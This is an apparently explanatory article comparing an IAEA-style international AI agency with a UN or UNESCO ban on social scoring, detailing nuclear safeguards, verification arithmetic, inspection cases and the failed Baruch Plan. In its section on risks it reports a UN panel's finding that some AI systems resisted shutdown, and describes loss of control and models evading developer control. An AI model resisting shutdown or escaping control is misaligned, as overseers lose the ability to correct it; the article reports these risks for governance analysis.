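# An IAEA-style international agency for AI, and a UN or UNESCO ban on social scoring

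## What are the two proposals, and what problem does each address?

Two proposals for governing artificial intelligence (AI) worldwide have been under discussion since the early 2020s. One would have governments create an international AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body in Vienna that promotes civilian nuclear technology and checks that states do not divert it to weapons. The other would have the United Nations, or UNESCO, its organisation for education, science and culture, ban social scoring. Social scoring here means evaluating or classifying people over time based on their social behaviour or personal characteristics, with consequences for how others treat them. Lawmakers have defined it in different ways.

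The agency would control a technology and the ban would prohibit a practice, and most of the practical differences follow from that. An inspector from an AI agency would want to know how powerful a model is and how well its developer guards it, and would care much less whether the customer is a hospital or a bank. The power of the software hardly matters for a ban on scoring. A city could deduct points from residents for unpaid fines or for attending a protest, and then bar low scorers from the trains, using an ordinary database that no AI agency would notice. The ban, in turn, would not cover a company that trained an extremely dangerous model but did not score citizens.

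An agency also presupposes that people will keep using AI, subject to conditions. A ban would make social scoring what diplomats call a red line, a use of AI that is prohibited whatever its benefits.

### What the agency is meant to prevent

The agency proposal concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, such as writing software, answering biology questions and operating a computer. More than 100 independent experts, including nominees from over 30 countries and intergovernmental organisations, worked on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. It sorts the risks of such models into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as lost jobs. Calls for an IAEA-like body are mostly about the worst cases of malicious use and malfunction.

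On misuse, the experts report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological or chemical weapon. It is hard to judge how much the difficulty of getting materials still holds novices back. In one competition, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, a skill useful to both attackers and defenders.

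The malfunction that matters most here is loss of control, in which AI systems "operate outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". The experts thought the systems they had studied were not capable of this, but their evidence stops at December 2025. In July 2026 a UN panel of 40 scientists and other experts reported that there is no scientific guarantee that AI will stay under human control. The panel also found that some systems had resisted attempts to shut them down, according to the Kurdish news outlet Rudaw. Resisting a shutdown is far less serious than escaping control permanently, and the lack of a guarantee doesn't mean people will lose control of AI. Still, the panel's findings help explain why some people want inspectors in place before anyone can show that they are necessary.

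Any agency would need a rule for deciding which models to monitor. The usual candidate is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). California's Senate Bill 53, archived as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), uses this measure. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second without pause, would take a little under four months to reach that threshold.

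Those figures show why compute appeals to people who think about verification, which means confirming that another party is keeping an agreed rule. Ten thousand chips need a large building and a lot of electricity, which are harder to hide than software.

The California law also puts numbers on catastrophe. It covers foreseeable and material risks that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have done one of the following:

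- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user

The legislators acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose catastrophic risks too, and they required a yearly review of the definitions. Those who use compute as a proxy for danger therefore know that it is a rough one.

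### What the ban is meant to prevent

The ban responds to a worry, older than AI, about what a state can do to people in its power. A court punishes someone for a particular act, under a rule the person could have known, and the accused can answer the charge. A general rating combines conduct from many parts of life into one judgement, which then affects how the person is treated in unrelated matters. Someone who pays a bill late might be denied a school place. Officials could use the rating to punish people without charging them, and could quietly reward loyalty. People who know about the rating may also censor themselves.

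Most people think of China's social credit system, a collection of national and local records, blacklists, rewards and ratings concerning the trustworthiness of firms and people, which may or may not closely fit the description above. AI increases the scale of social scoring because software can watch and classify a whole population, while clerks could keep files on only part of it. The South China Morning Post's *UN agency pushes global AI ethics norm* reports that Gabriela Ramos, speaking for UNESCO, called the technologies of social scoring and mass surveillance "invasive" and said that they infringe human rights, but did not name any country.

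The two dangers also threaten different people, which probably matters more for diplomacy than any technical point. An engineered pathogen or a runaway model would spread across borders, so every government has a selfish reason to want its neighbours inspected. A scoring system mainly harms the residents of the state that runs it. A government that gave up scoring would gain little if others did the same, so the usual arms control bargain, in which each side accepts limits to secure limits on the other, is mostly missing.

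### Who could make such rules

UNGM's *The UN System Organizations*, a page on the UN's procurement site, divides the UN system into several kinds of body. The Secretariat and bodies such as UNICEF are part of the United Nations proper. Specialised agencies, including UNESCO and the International Civil Aviation Organization, have their own governing bodies, staff and budgets, and report to the UN's Economic and Social Council. The IAEA is a "related organization", a separate category, and works with the UN under a cooperation agreement.

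The distinction affects enforcement. The IAEA explains in *The "Atoms for Peace" Agency* that it reports every year to the General Assembly and, when appropriate, to the Security Council on states that break their safeguards obligations. (Safeguards are the accounting, monitoring and inspection measures the agency uses to verify that nuclear material stays in peaceful use.) The Security Council can impose sanctions but the Economic and Social Council cannot, so a UNESCO ban would start with a less direct connection to those who could enforce it.

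The form of the rule matters as much as the body that adopts it. Soft law consists of agreed international texts that state what governments should do but do not legally bind them. A convention is a treaty that binds only the states that ratify it, so even if UNESCO's members voted to adopt one, it would not bind a government that declined to ratify it.

### The calls of 2023

The idea of an "IAEA for AI" became widely known in the spring of 2023, about half a year after the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT. In *Governance of superintelligence* (22 May 2023), OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and his colleagues Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever thought that the world would eventually need "something like an IAEA for superintelligence efforts", meaning efforts to build AI far more capable than any system of the day. OpenAI had already called for such a regulator at a US Senate hearing,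 according to The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence*.

The three men proposed that any project above a certain threshold of capability, or of resources such as compute, come under an international authority. The authority could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards, and restrict how widely developers deployed a system and how they secured it. Tracking compute and energy use would give "some hope" that the scheme could work. Companies could begin by adopting parts of it voluntarily, and individual countries could follow.

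The proposal would limit the agency to existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival, and leave questions such as what an AI may say to each country. Social scoring would presumably also be left to each country. Models below the threshold would not need licences or audits. The proposal judged the risks of existing systems to be in line with those of other internet technologies, so it would have placed very few requirements on the products that OpenAI was selling at the time.

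"Governance of superintelligence" rejects the idea of stopping superintelligence outright, since that would take "something like a global surveillance regime" and might still fail. Its reasons include the falling cost of building superintelligence and the fast-growing number of builders. Both trends would also weaken the proposed agency, which would find the projects it must inspect by how much they spend on computing.

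Altman promoted the idea on a world tour. In Abu Dhabi on 6 June, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI's Sam Altman calls for an international agency* (2023), he told his audience "We face existential risk" and cited the IAEA as an example of the world agreeing on guard rails for a very dangerous technology. He called his message nuanced, because AI was "not that dangerous today but it can get dangerous fast". The AP also reported that rights groups accuse the United Arab Emirates, where he was speaking, of using spying software against activists and journalists. Such surveillance is much closer to the concern behind a ban on social scoring than to anything Altman wanted an agency to inspect.

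Six days later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, held a press briefing in New York on disinformation. A journalist asked whether the UN should bring governments together over AI, and Guterres replied that he "would be favourable to the idea" of an agency inspired by the IAEA. Reuters' *UN chief backs idea of global AI watchdog like nuclear agency* (2023) presented this as support for a proposal by AI executives. The link had some basis, since Altman had recently met the UN's senior managers. According to the briefing transcript, *Secretary-General Urges Broad Engagement from All Stakeholders*, a reporter pressed for detail and Guterres answered that "only Member States can create it". He liked the IAEA's solid base of knowledge and the fact that it had "some regulatory functions", which he admitted were limited.

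By 18 July, when the Security Council held its first debate on AI, the idea had become less specific. In *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, Guterres welcomed calls from some member states for a new UN entity and named three possible models: the IAEA, which sends inspectors; the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets technical standards; and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses research but does no inspections. The new entity would help countries to benefit from AI, reduce its risks and run agreed "mechanisms of monitoring and governance". This remit is broad enough to include checks on social scoring.

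Guterres also told the Council that AI would be hard to govern because powerful models were already available to the public, private companies led the field to a degree with few parallels in other strategic technologies, and AI tools, unlike nuclear material, could move around the world "leaving very little trace". The last point is a central difficulty for the nuclear comparison, which Guterres himself favoured.

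Of his three models, the UN has since followed the climate panel most closely. In 2025 the General Assembly established a scientific panel on AI, which reported in July 2026. *AI explained*, from the UN's regional information centre (UNRIC), describes the panel's role as "scientific rather than regulatory". Heads of AI companies also proposed their own versions of an agency with inspectors in 2026.

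### A rule on scoring that already exists

The campaign for a ban on social scoring, by contrast, starts from a principle that governments have already agreed on. On 23 November 2021, eighteen months before OpenAI's text, UNESCO's General Conference adopted the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (published in 2022). Paragraph 26 states that AI systems "should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes".

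UNESCO's rule on social scoring is soft law, although some newspapers called it a ban. The General Conference recommended that states apply the text "on a voluntary basis". UNESCO had 193 member states at the time, and IPS's *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021) pointed out that they included countries known to use AI for the kind of surveillance the text rejects. The remaining question is therefore whether governments will make the rule binding and let someone check that they follow it.

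At his June 2023 briefing, Guterres said he preferred soft law and codes of conduct where technology moves so fast that norms soon go out of date. Red lines, such as the ban on autonomous weapons he had long sought, needed international law, which only states can make. Social scoring looks like a candidate for a red line, because a rule about how a government may treat people does not go out of date when a new AI model comes out. But a convention would bind only the states that ratified it, and the governments that would have to give up the most surveillance have the least reason to ratify.

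## How does the IAEA check what states do, and how well has it worked?

A nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and the civilian nuclear industry can produce both. Plutonium forms inside reactor fuel, and a reprocessing plant can chemically separate it. An enrichment plant raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Natural uranium is less than 1% uranium-235. Most power reactors need 3 to 5%, and bomb designers want about 90%, which the same enrichment machines can reach if they keep running. So the IAEA mostly tracks material. Its inspectors try to verify that a state's plutonium and uranium are where the state says they are and, since the 1990s, that it has no more hidden elsewhere.

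### Who runs the agency

The IAEA's founding treaty, its Statute, opened for signature in October 1956 and created two governing bodies, the General Conference and the Board of Governors. Every member state has one vote in the General Conference, which meets once a year, approves the budget and elects most of the Board. The 35-seat Board does nearly everything else, including judging whether a state has broken its obligations.

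The outgoing Board fills some of those seats itself. It designates the ten member states most advanced in nuclear technology. If any of eight world regions has no country among the ten, the Board adds that region's most advanced member. In practice it designates 13 countries, according to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024). The General Conference elects the other 22, mostly by regional quota, including five from Latin America and four each from Western Europe and Africa. Niger, Peru, Saudi Arabia and Togo were among the eleven elected in 2025 (IAEA, 2025). Elected members serve two years and cannot stand for immediate re-election, but the Board can designate the leading nuclear countries every year. States have argued about who gets a seat since before the agency existed. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026) traces seven decades of negotiation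 over the Board, which began with 23 members.

No member of the IAEA's Board of Governors has a veto, so a simple majority of those voting can find a state in breach even if Russia, China or the United States objects.

The Board also appoints the Director General, with the Conference's approval, for four-year terms. Rafael Grossi has held the post since 2019. The staff may not take instructions from any government or disclose industrial secrets they learn on the job. In the mid-2020s the agency had about 2,500 staff and a regular budget of a little over €400 million a year, more than a third of which went to safeguards.

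### From an agreement to an accusation

Joining the IAEA does not by itself open a country to inspection. Under the Statute, the agency applies safeguards to its own projects and wherever states ask it to. For most countries, the obligation to accept inspection comes from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which requires every member without nuclear weapons to sign a comprehensive safeguards agreement covering all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities. The obligations are lightest for the five nuclear-weapon states that the treaty recognises. Their agreements are voluntary, and they choose which civilian plants to offer for inspection. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the NPT and accept safeguards only on particular facilities or items.

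Once an agreement is in force, the state has to declare its nuclear material. Plant operators divide their sites into accounting zones, record everything that enters or leaves each zone, and periodically stop to count the material there. They then compile a physical inventory listing, which covers the type, quantity, location and form (such as pellets, powder or gas) of all the material on a site (Krawec, 2026, *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*). A national authority collects these records and reports to the IAEA.

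The state must also give the IAEA the designs of its facilities. Under the original rule, it could wait until 180 days before nuclear material arrived at a new plant. The current rule requires the first information as soon as the government decides to build, so inspectors can plan their measurements before construction starts. Iran stopped following the current rule in 2021. Every other country with significant nuclear activities and a comprehensive agreement applies it.

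The agency then sends inspectors. The Statute provides for "access at all times to all places and data" that they need, but the agreements are narrower, and a routine visit normally covers measuring points agreed in advance. State officials may accompany the inspectors but must not delay them. The inspectors compare the operator's books with the material, take their own measurements, and collect samples for laboratory analysis. Between visits, seals and cameras show whether anyone has moved anything. In 2025 the agency carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). It also collected nearly 1,000 samples, kept nearly 1,400 cameras running and checked more than 24,000 seals.

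In Vienna, analysts compare the state's declarations and the inspectors' findings with any other information they can get, including trade data, tips from other governments, and more than 2,800 commercial satellite images in 2025. Krawec describes an in-house database that collects news reports, scientific papers and social media posts twice a day. Each analyst covers a set of countries and removes whatever the software has misfiled. About once a year, they reach a conclusion on each state. Krawec thinks the system works because the sources overlap, so a government that wants to cheat has to make its paperwork, buildings and imports all fit the same false account.

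If inspectors find a breach, they report it to the Director General, who informs the Board. The Board calls on the state to remedy it and reports the breach to all members, the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. It can also cut off the agency's technical help and ask for the return of any material or equipment supplied. The General Conference can suspend a persistent violator's membership privileges, including its vote, by a two-thirds majority. The agency has no heavier penalty, and suspension is unlikely to stop a government that is prepared to build a bomb in secret. Sanctions and military action are matters for the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block them.

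### How much plutonium can go missing?

The inspectors' basic tool is a sum that any warehouse manager would recognise:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If no material has been lost, stolen or mismeasured, the difference between the recorded and measured amounts is zero. The agency compares any difference with a "significant quantity", its rough measure of what a state would need for one bomb. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman 2005) gives this as 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The agency aims to detect the loss of that much within a month if the material has not been in a reactor since it was separated or enriched. For plutonium still in used fuel, it allows three months because the state would first have to extract the plutonium.

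Nuclear material is easy to account for at an ordinary power station. Fuel arrives in numbered assemblies, and the IAEA's safeguards glossary classes most reactors as "item facilities", where inspectors can count and identify objects. Accounting is much harder at a reprocessing plant, because the plutonium is in solution or powder and has to be measured.

Suppose such a plant starts the year with 300 kg of plutonium, takes in 7,500 kg, ships 7,400 kg and has 390 kg left at the end. That leaves 300 + 7,500 − 7,400 − 390 = 10 kg unaccounted for, which is more than a bomb's worth. But if the measurements of what passes through the plant are uncertain by 1%, or 75 kg, inspectors can learn almost nothing from a gap of 10 kg, and little more from a gap of zero.

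Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, takes a real example from a 1990 paper by Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Miller looked at the large plant planned at Rokkasho in Japan. The agency used to estimate the smallest loss that accounting could reliably detect as

E = 3.29 × δ × A

where δ is the relative measurement error and A is the amount of plutonium passing through between two physical counts. Miller's figures imply about 7,480 kg a year. With a 1% error and one count a year, E is 246 kg, or more than 30 significant quantities.

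The 3.29 combines a limit on false alarms with a target for detecting theft. One standard deviation of error here is about 75 kg. To keep false alarms down to 5%, inspectors can raise an alarm only when the gap exceeds 1.645 standard deviations, or 123 kg. For a real theft to trigger that alarm 95% of the time, it has to exceed this threshold by another 1.645 standard deviations, which makes 3.29 in total. Stealing exactly 8 kg would raise the chance of an alarm from 5% to only about 6%.

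Counting every month instead of once a year lowers the formula's result to about 20 kg, which is still two and a half significant quantities. With one count a year, the measurement error would have to fall to about 0.03% for inspectors to reliably detect a loss of 8 kg.

Large amounts of plutonium have gone unaccounted for at two plants in Tokai, Japan. At a plutonium fuel plant, dust stuck to the equipment until 69 kg was unaccounted for by 1994. The IAEA wanted the operator to cut open the sealed boxes and measure the dust directly, but the operator refused until an American campaign group made the dispute public. The operator then spent $100 million on cleaning and replacing equipment, and by late 1996 it had reduced the gap to less than 10 kg. Dawn reported in 2003 that the reprocessing plant had extracted 6,890 kg of plutonium since 1977, 206 kg less than officials had estimated. Japan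 later attributed all but 59 kg of the shortfall to waste, fuel casings and radioactive decay, but Lyman doubted that anyone could measure those losses so exactly.

Nobody has shown that any of this plutonium went into a weapon. Lyman argues that the agency was too slow to treat unexplained gaps as violations, and the Tokai dispute supports his argument. However, his paper is from 2005, and the formula covers only the accounts. A thief would also have to get the plutonium past cameras, seals and radiation detectors. Few countries run a plant of this kind, so the weakness is serious in only a few places. For most states, what they have not declared is a bigger problem.

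### What the agency learned from Iraq

Iraq had joined the NPT and signed a comprehensive safeguards agreement, and inspectors regularly checked its declared material without finding anything seriously wrong. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers from the Security Council discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, a site the agency's inspectors had visited for years. They had checked the declared material in the declared buildings, but had little practical means of inspecting the other buildings there.

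The agency responded with the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement whose model text the Board approved in 1997. It requires states to declare more, including uranium mines, research on the fuel cycle that involves no nuclear material, the manufacture of parts such as centrifuge rotors, and exports of specialised equipment. Inspectors can ask for access to places beyond the usual measuring points, normally with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours for a building on a site they are already visiting. They can also wipe surfaces with cloth and send the swipes to a laboratory. Enrichment and reprocessing shed microscopic particles that are very hard to clean away, and a single particle can show how highly enriched the uranium was.

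When a country has only a basic agreement, the agency can normally tell other governments that the country's declared material has stayed in peaceful use. If the country also has the protocol, the agency may be able to add that it has found no sign of undeclared material anywhere in the country.

States choose whether to accept the Additional Protocol, and about 140 have done so. Iran signed it in 2003 but never ratified it. Iran followed the protocol provisionally until 2006 and again under the 2015 nuclear deal, then stopped in February 2021. According to Lyman, the agency's head of safeguards conceded that even the protocol would not be enough to find every secret site.

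### Iraq again, North Korea and Syria

The agency later had one of its clearest successes in Iraq. Its inspectors dismantled the country's nuclear programme in the 1990s and returned in late 2002, when the United States alleged that Saddam Hussein had revived it. In March 2003 the Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that the inspectors had found no evidence of this. The United States and its allies invaded within weeks anyway, and they found no revived programme either.

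In North Korea the agency discovered the deception itself. The government opened its sites to inspectors in 1992 and declared that it had separated a tiny amount of plutonium on one occasion. Laboratory analysis of the inspectors' samples indicated that it had done so several times. The agency asked to examine two suspected waste stores, and North Korea refused. In 1993 the Board reported the country to the Security Council, which did little more than urge it to cooperate. A deal with the United States froze the programme from 1994 until the deal collapsed in 2002. North Korea then expelled the inspectors, announced its withdrawal from the NPT, and tested a bomb in 2006. It is the only state to have joined the treaty without nuclear weapons and then built one.

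In 2007, Israel bombed a suspected reactor in Syria that the agency had not discovered. Inspectors visited the site the following year and found particles of processed uranium. The Board reported Syria to the Security Council in 2011, but the Council took no action. Progress came only after Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024 and the new authorities let inspectors into sites of interest. In September 2026, Grossi cited the work of verifying Syria's compliance as a success and spoke of moving such problems "from the column of concerning issues to the column of normalcy", according to Global Issues' *IAEA chief underscores commitment to nuclear safety and verification* (2026).

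### Iran before and after the strikes

Iran is the agency's longest case and the most serious one now open. An exiled opposition group exposed its secret facilities in 2002. Inspectors documented breaches over several years, and in 2006 the Board reported Iran to the Security Council, which imposed sanctions. Under a 2015 deal, Iran limited its programme and accepted unusually thorough inspections in return for sanctions relief. The United States withdrew from the deal in 2018. Wasil and colleagues point out that Iran kept complying at first, as the agency's reports confirmed, and reduced its compliance as American sanctions intensified.

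On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement for failing, since 2019, to cooperate over undeclared material at several sites. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States joined the attacks on 22 June. By the end of the month the agency had decided to withdraw all its inspectors from Iran for their safety. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), Grossi's report of 4 June, records that Iran passed a law suspending cooperation in July 2025, agreed new inspection procedures in Cairo in September, and cancelled them in November, on the day the Board adopted another resolution against it. It also records that the United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and that the agency stopped its inspections for a second time.

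Before the first attack, the agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, and inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of it. At 60%, that stock would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections* reports that, by the same yardstick, the stock would be enough for ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. In June 2026 Grossi reported that the agency could no longer give any information about the size, composition or whereabouts of Iran's enriched uranium. Satellite images had shown regular traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex in Isfahan where Iran had stored some of it, but they could not show what the vehicles were carrying.

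In the first days of June 2026, inspectors returned to the power station at Bushehr but to none of the other facilities. By November, little had changed. Iran had also declared a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, on the day of the Board's finding. The agency had planned to inspect it the next morning, when the bombing began. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material.

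At the Security Council in October 2026, Grossi urged Iran to grant immediate access, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). But the following month he suggested "incremental steps" in a report, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

Iran argues that the attacks made normal inspections impossible. It also points out that the United States sits on the Board and would see the inspectors' findings, which could help to choose targets for further strikes. The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* reports the Western reply that no technical obstacle remains and that Iran is "stonewalling". Iran's argument about targets is self-serving, since it was already restricting inspectors before the attacks, but it is hard to dismiss. A state has to believe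 that opening its facilities will make it safer, and after two wars in nine months Iran can claim that it would not.

The formal process has moved slowly too. On 10 June 2026, the IAEA's Board passed a resolution demanding access without delay, by 21 votes to 3 with 10 abstentions. A year after its finding, the Board had still not settled the timing or content of the report that the Statute requires it to send to the Security Council. UN sanctions had already returned without that report in September 2025, after Britain, France and Germany invoked a clause of the 2015 deal over objections from Russia and China.

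### Has the agency failed?

In *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?*, Wasil (2024) argues that the IAEA inspects, evaluates and reports, but enforcement depends on what powerful governments want, which changes over time. His main example is the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which weakened after a new American president rejected it. His criticism is more limited than that of some critics of an "IAEA for AI", who think the original has already failed and should not be copied. He still values the inspectors, whose briefings gave governments trusted information during negotiations with Iran in the 2000s. He expects any such agreement to work better in some decades than in others, and would judge an AI agreement by whether it bought time for safety research.

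In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) rejects the charge that the IAEA has failed, saying that most assessments find it remarkably successful at building agreement on safeguards, promoting nuclear energy and monitoring for violations. He makes this claim in one sentence and cites one literature review. He also notes that the first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and that 178 countries now belong to the agency. This shows that the agency has grown, but membership is weak evidence of compliance, since Iran is also a member.

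There is better evidence for Belfield's side. No state is known to have secretly built a bomb from material that the agency was inspecting at the time. North Korea came closest, but it expelled the inspectors first. By contrast, Wasil and colleagues write that the Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification system, and that the Soviet Union violated it with a secret weapons programme until defectors exposed it. Inspections do not fully explain the nuclear record, because many governments never wanted a bomb or relied on an ally that had one.

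The agency has been much less reliable at finding what states hide. In three of the four cases, the first exposure came from outside its routine inspections. Iraq's hidden work came to light after it lost a war, Syria's after an air strike, and Iran's through an opposition group. In North Korea, inspectors found the evidence in their own samples. The Additional Protocol was meant to help the agency detect hidden work, and it probably does where states accept it, but North Korea and Syria never brought it into force, and Iran stopped applying it when relations worsened.

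## What does nuclear history suggest about creating such a body for AI?

People who call for an "IAEA for AI" are arguing from precedent. They seldom spell the argument out, but it runs roughly like this:

1. Nuclear technology could destroy cities but also had valuable civilian uses, so governments wanted to control it without giving it up.
2. The United States and the Soviet Union were bitter rivals, but both feared its spread.
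3. Both therefore accepted an international agency with inspectors, and the agency has mostly worked.
4. Frontier AI resembles nuclear technology in the ways that made this possible.
5. So today's rivals could accept a similar agency for AI, and should.

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*. They want governments to be able to halt large AI training runs worldwide, and cite the NPT and the IAEA, among other regimes, to show that law, verification and cooperation can together control a dangerous technology.

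The IAEA's mixed record at catching cheats affects how good a model it is for an AI agency. The case for copying it also assumes that rival states accepted the IAEA for reasons that could apply again, and the history is less encouraging about that.

### The stronger plan that failed

The first detailed American proposal after Hiroshima went much further than inspection. In January 1946 the State Department set up a committee under Dean Acheson, one of its most senior officials, to develop a policy on international control of atomic energy. The committee relied on five consultants. David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company, chaired them, and J. Robert Oppenheimer was their physicist. According to their Acheson-Lilienthal report, the consultants began by looking for a way to make inspection provide security, but they gave up on that approach.

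Civilian reactors were the main difficulty, since they also make plutonium. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, reprinted by Atomic Archive, concluded that no inspection system could give reasonable security against the diversion of nuclear material to bombs while rival nations ran the reactors. It also argued that a ban enforced by inspection would encourage secret cheating. A 1946 paper for the American Joint Chiefs of Staff, in the State Department's published records, also found no realistic inspection system in view.

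The consultants proposed international ownership instead. An Atomic Development Authority under the UN would own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could make bomb material, while countries could operate safer reactors under its licence. Inspectors would no longer need to work out what a mine was for, because any mine outside the Authority would be illegal. The Authority would also do its own research, because the consultants thought a body that only policed others would soon know too little to recognise new dangers and would not attract good scientists. An AI agency that only inspected would face the same problem, probably sooner.

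Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, add that the Authority would have spread its plants across several countries, so that no country would be far ahead if the scheme collapsed. They also point out that the plan relied on making "denatured" reactor fuel that nobody could use in a bomb, which experts at the time wrongly believed was possible.

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present American policy. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for other people's report, so he changed it, partly by returning mining and refining to private industry. On 14 June 1946 he addressed the new UN Atomic Energy Commission. According to Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, with no veto to protect them. The United States would stop making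 bombs and dispose of its stock only once an adequate system of control was working.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Governments would first ban atomic bombs and destroy existing ones within three months. Each country would punish violations under its own law, and the veto would stay. Neither side showed any willingness to compromise over the next six months, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. On 31 December ten of the commission's twelve members voted for Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could still veto it in the Security Council.

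### Why the Soviet Union refused

In August 1945, Stalin ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. His papers, described in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, show that he followed the UN talks closely, but mostly with an eye to how the Soviet position looked. In October 1946, a scientific adviser warned that the Soviet Union seemed to oppose verification altogether. The following month, Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies, but placed them within the Security Council system, where he had a veto. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb.

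In 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union did not both fear the bomb's spread, because the Soviet Union was the next country that would have it. Many American officials were not very worried either. Zaidi and Dafoe describe a widespread belief that Soviet industry was too backward to catch up soon. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

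Even a Soviet leader who wanted a deal would have had trouble accepting the American plan. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, observed that the Soviet Union's only bargaining advantages were that the Americans did not know how far its research had got or how much uranium it had. Under the plan, it would
 reveal both early, while the United States would keep its bombs until the end. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, Soviet diplomats also argued that talks could not be fair while the Americans could use their nuclear monopoly to coerce others. One of the Soviet scientific advisers expected any international authority to be American in reality.

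Inspections thorough enough to reassure the United States would also have shown it which Soviet sites to bomb. The Soviet Union had some reason to worry about this, since several American generals favoured a preventive attack while the United States was the only nuclear power, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted it to threaten war. Iran has made a similar complaint since 2025.

Zaidi and Dafoe think the plan faced so many obstacles that removing any one would not have saved it. Better policymaking would have helped with the self-inflicted ones, but they doubt it would have produced an agreement. Baruch fought hard over the veto, though critics such as Acheson pointed out that it hardly mattered, because if a great power broke the treaty the only real sanction would be war. Truman had appointed Baruch largely to please Congress and soon regretted it. Scientists who supported international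 control spent much of 1946 on a domestic fight over whether soldiers or civilians should run the American programme. Much of the public believed in a single "atomic secret" that the government could keep, even though physicists repeatedly explained that there wasn't one.

Zaidi and Dafoe draw some encouraging lessons for other technologies. If an invention is frightening enough and arrives during a crisis, officials will seriously consider proposals that would normally seem naive. Some of their support will be cynical or brief, so advocates need scientists who understand politics, and possibly people who care mainly about national power. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that this is a single case, that one large shock could have changed its outcome, and that historians know far more about the American side than the Soviet one.

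### What the two powers accepted instead

In his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the UN General Assembly on 8 December 1953, President Eisenhower made a much smaller proposal. By then both the United States and the Soviet Union had the bomb. He suggested that governments give some of their uranium and other nuclear material to an international agency, which would supply it for medicine, farming and electricity. Neither power would have to disarm or open its weapons plants first. The Soviet Union initially wanted a ban on the bomb before anything else, but it later joined the negotiations over the agency's Statute, and the IAEA was founded in 1957. The agency never became an important supplier of nuclear fuel, and its inspection work started small.

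The larger obligations came with the NPT, which opened for signature in 1968. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept inspection. In return, the treaty recognised their right to civilian nuclear technology and promised them help with it. All parties, including those with nuclear weapons, agreed to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Belfield points to the treaty's export rule, which lets members supply nuclear material and equipment to states without nuclear weapons only under IAEA safeguards. A government that wanted a reactor therefore had a practical reason to let inspectors in.

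| Year | Step | Years after Hiroshima |
|---|---|---|
| 1946 | Baruch Plan fails | 1 |
| 1953 | Atoms for Peace speech | 8 |
| 1957 | IAEA founded | 12 |
| 1961 | First safeguards rules, for small reactors | 16 |
| 1968 | NPT opens for signature | 23 |
| 1971 | Model agreement for inspecting all of a state's peaceful nuclear material | 26 |
| 1997 | Additional Protocol, aimed at hidden sites | 52 |

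By 1968 the United States and the Soviet Union both feared the spread of nuclear weapons, which Britain, France and China had already tested. Boudreaux and colleagues argue in a 2025 study that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both gained from preventing other countries from getting the bomb.

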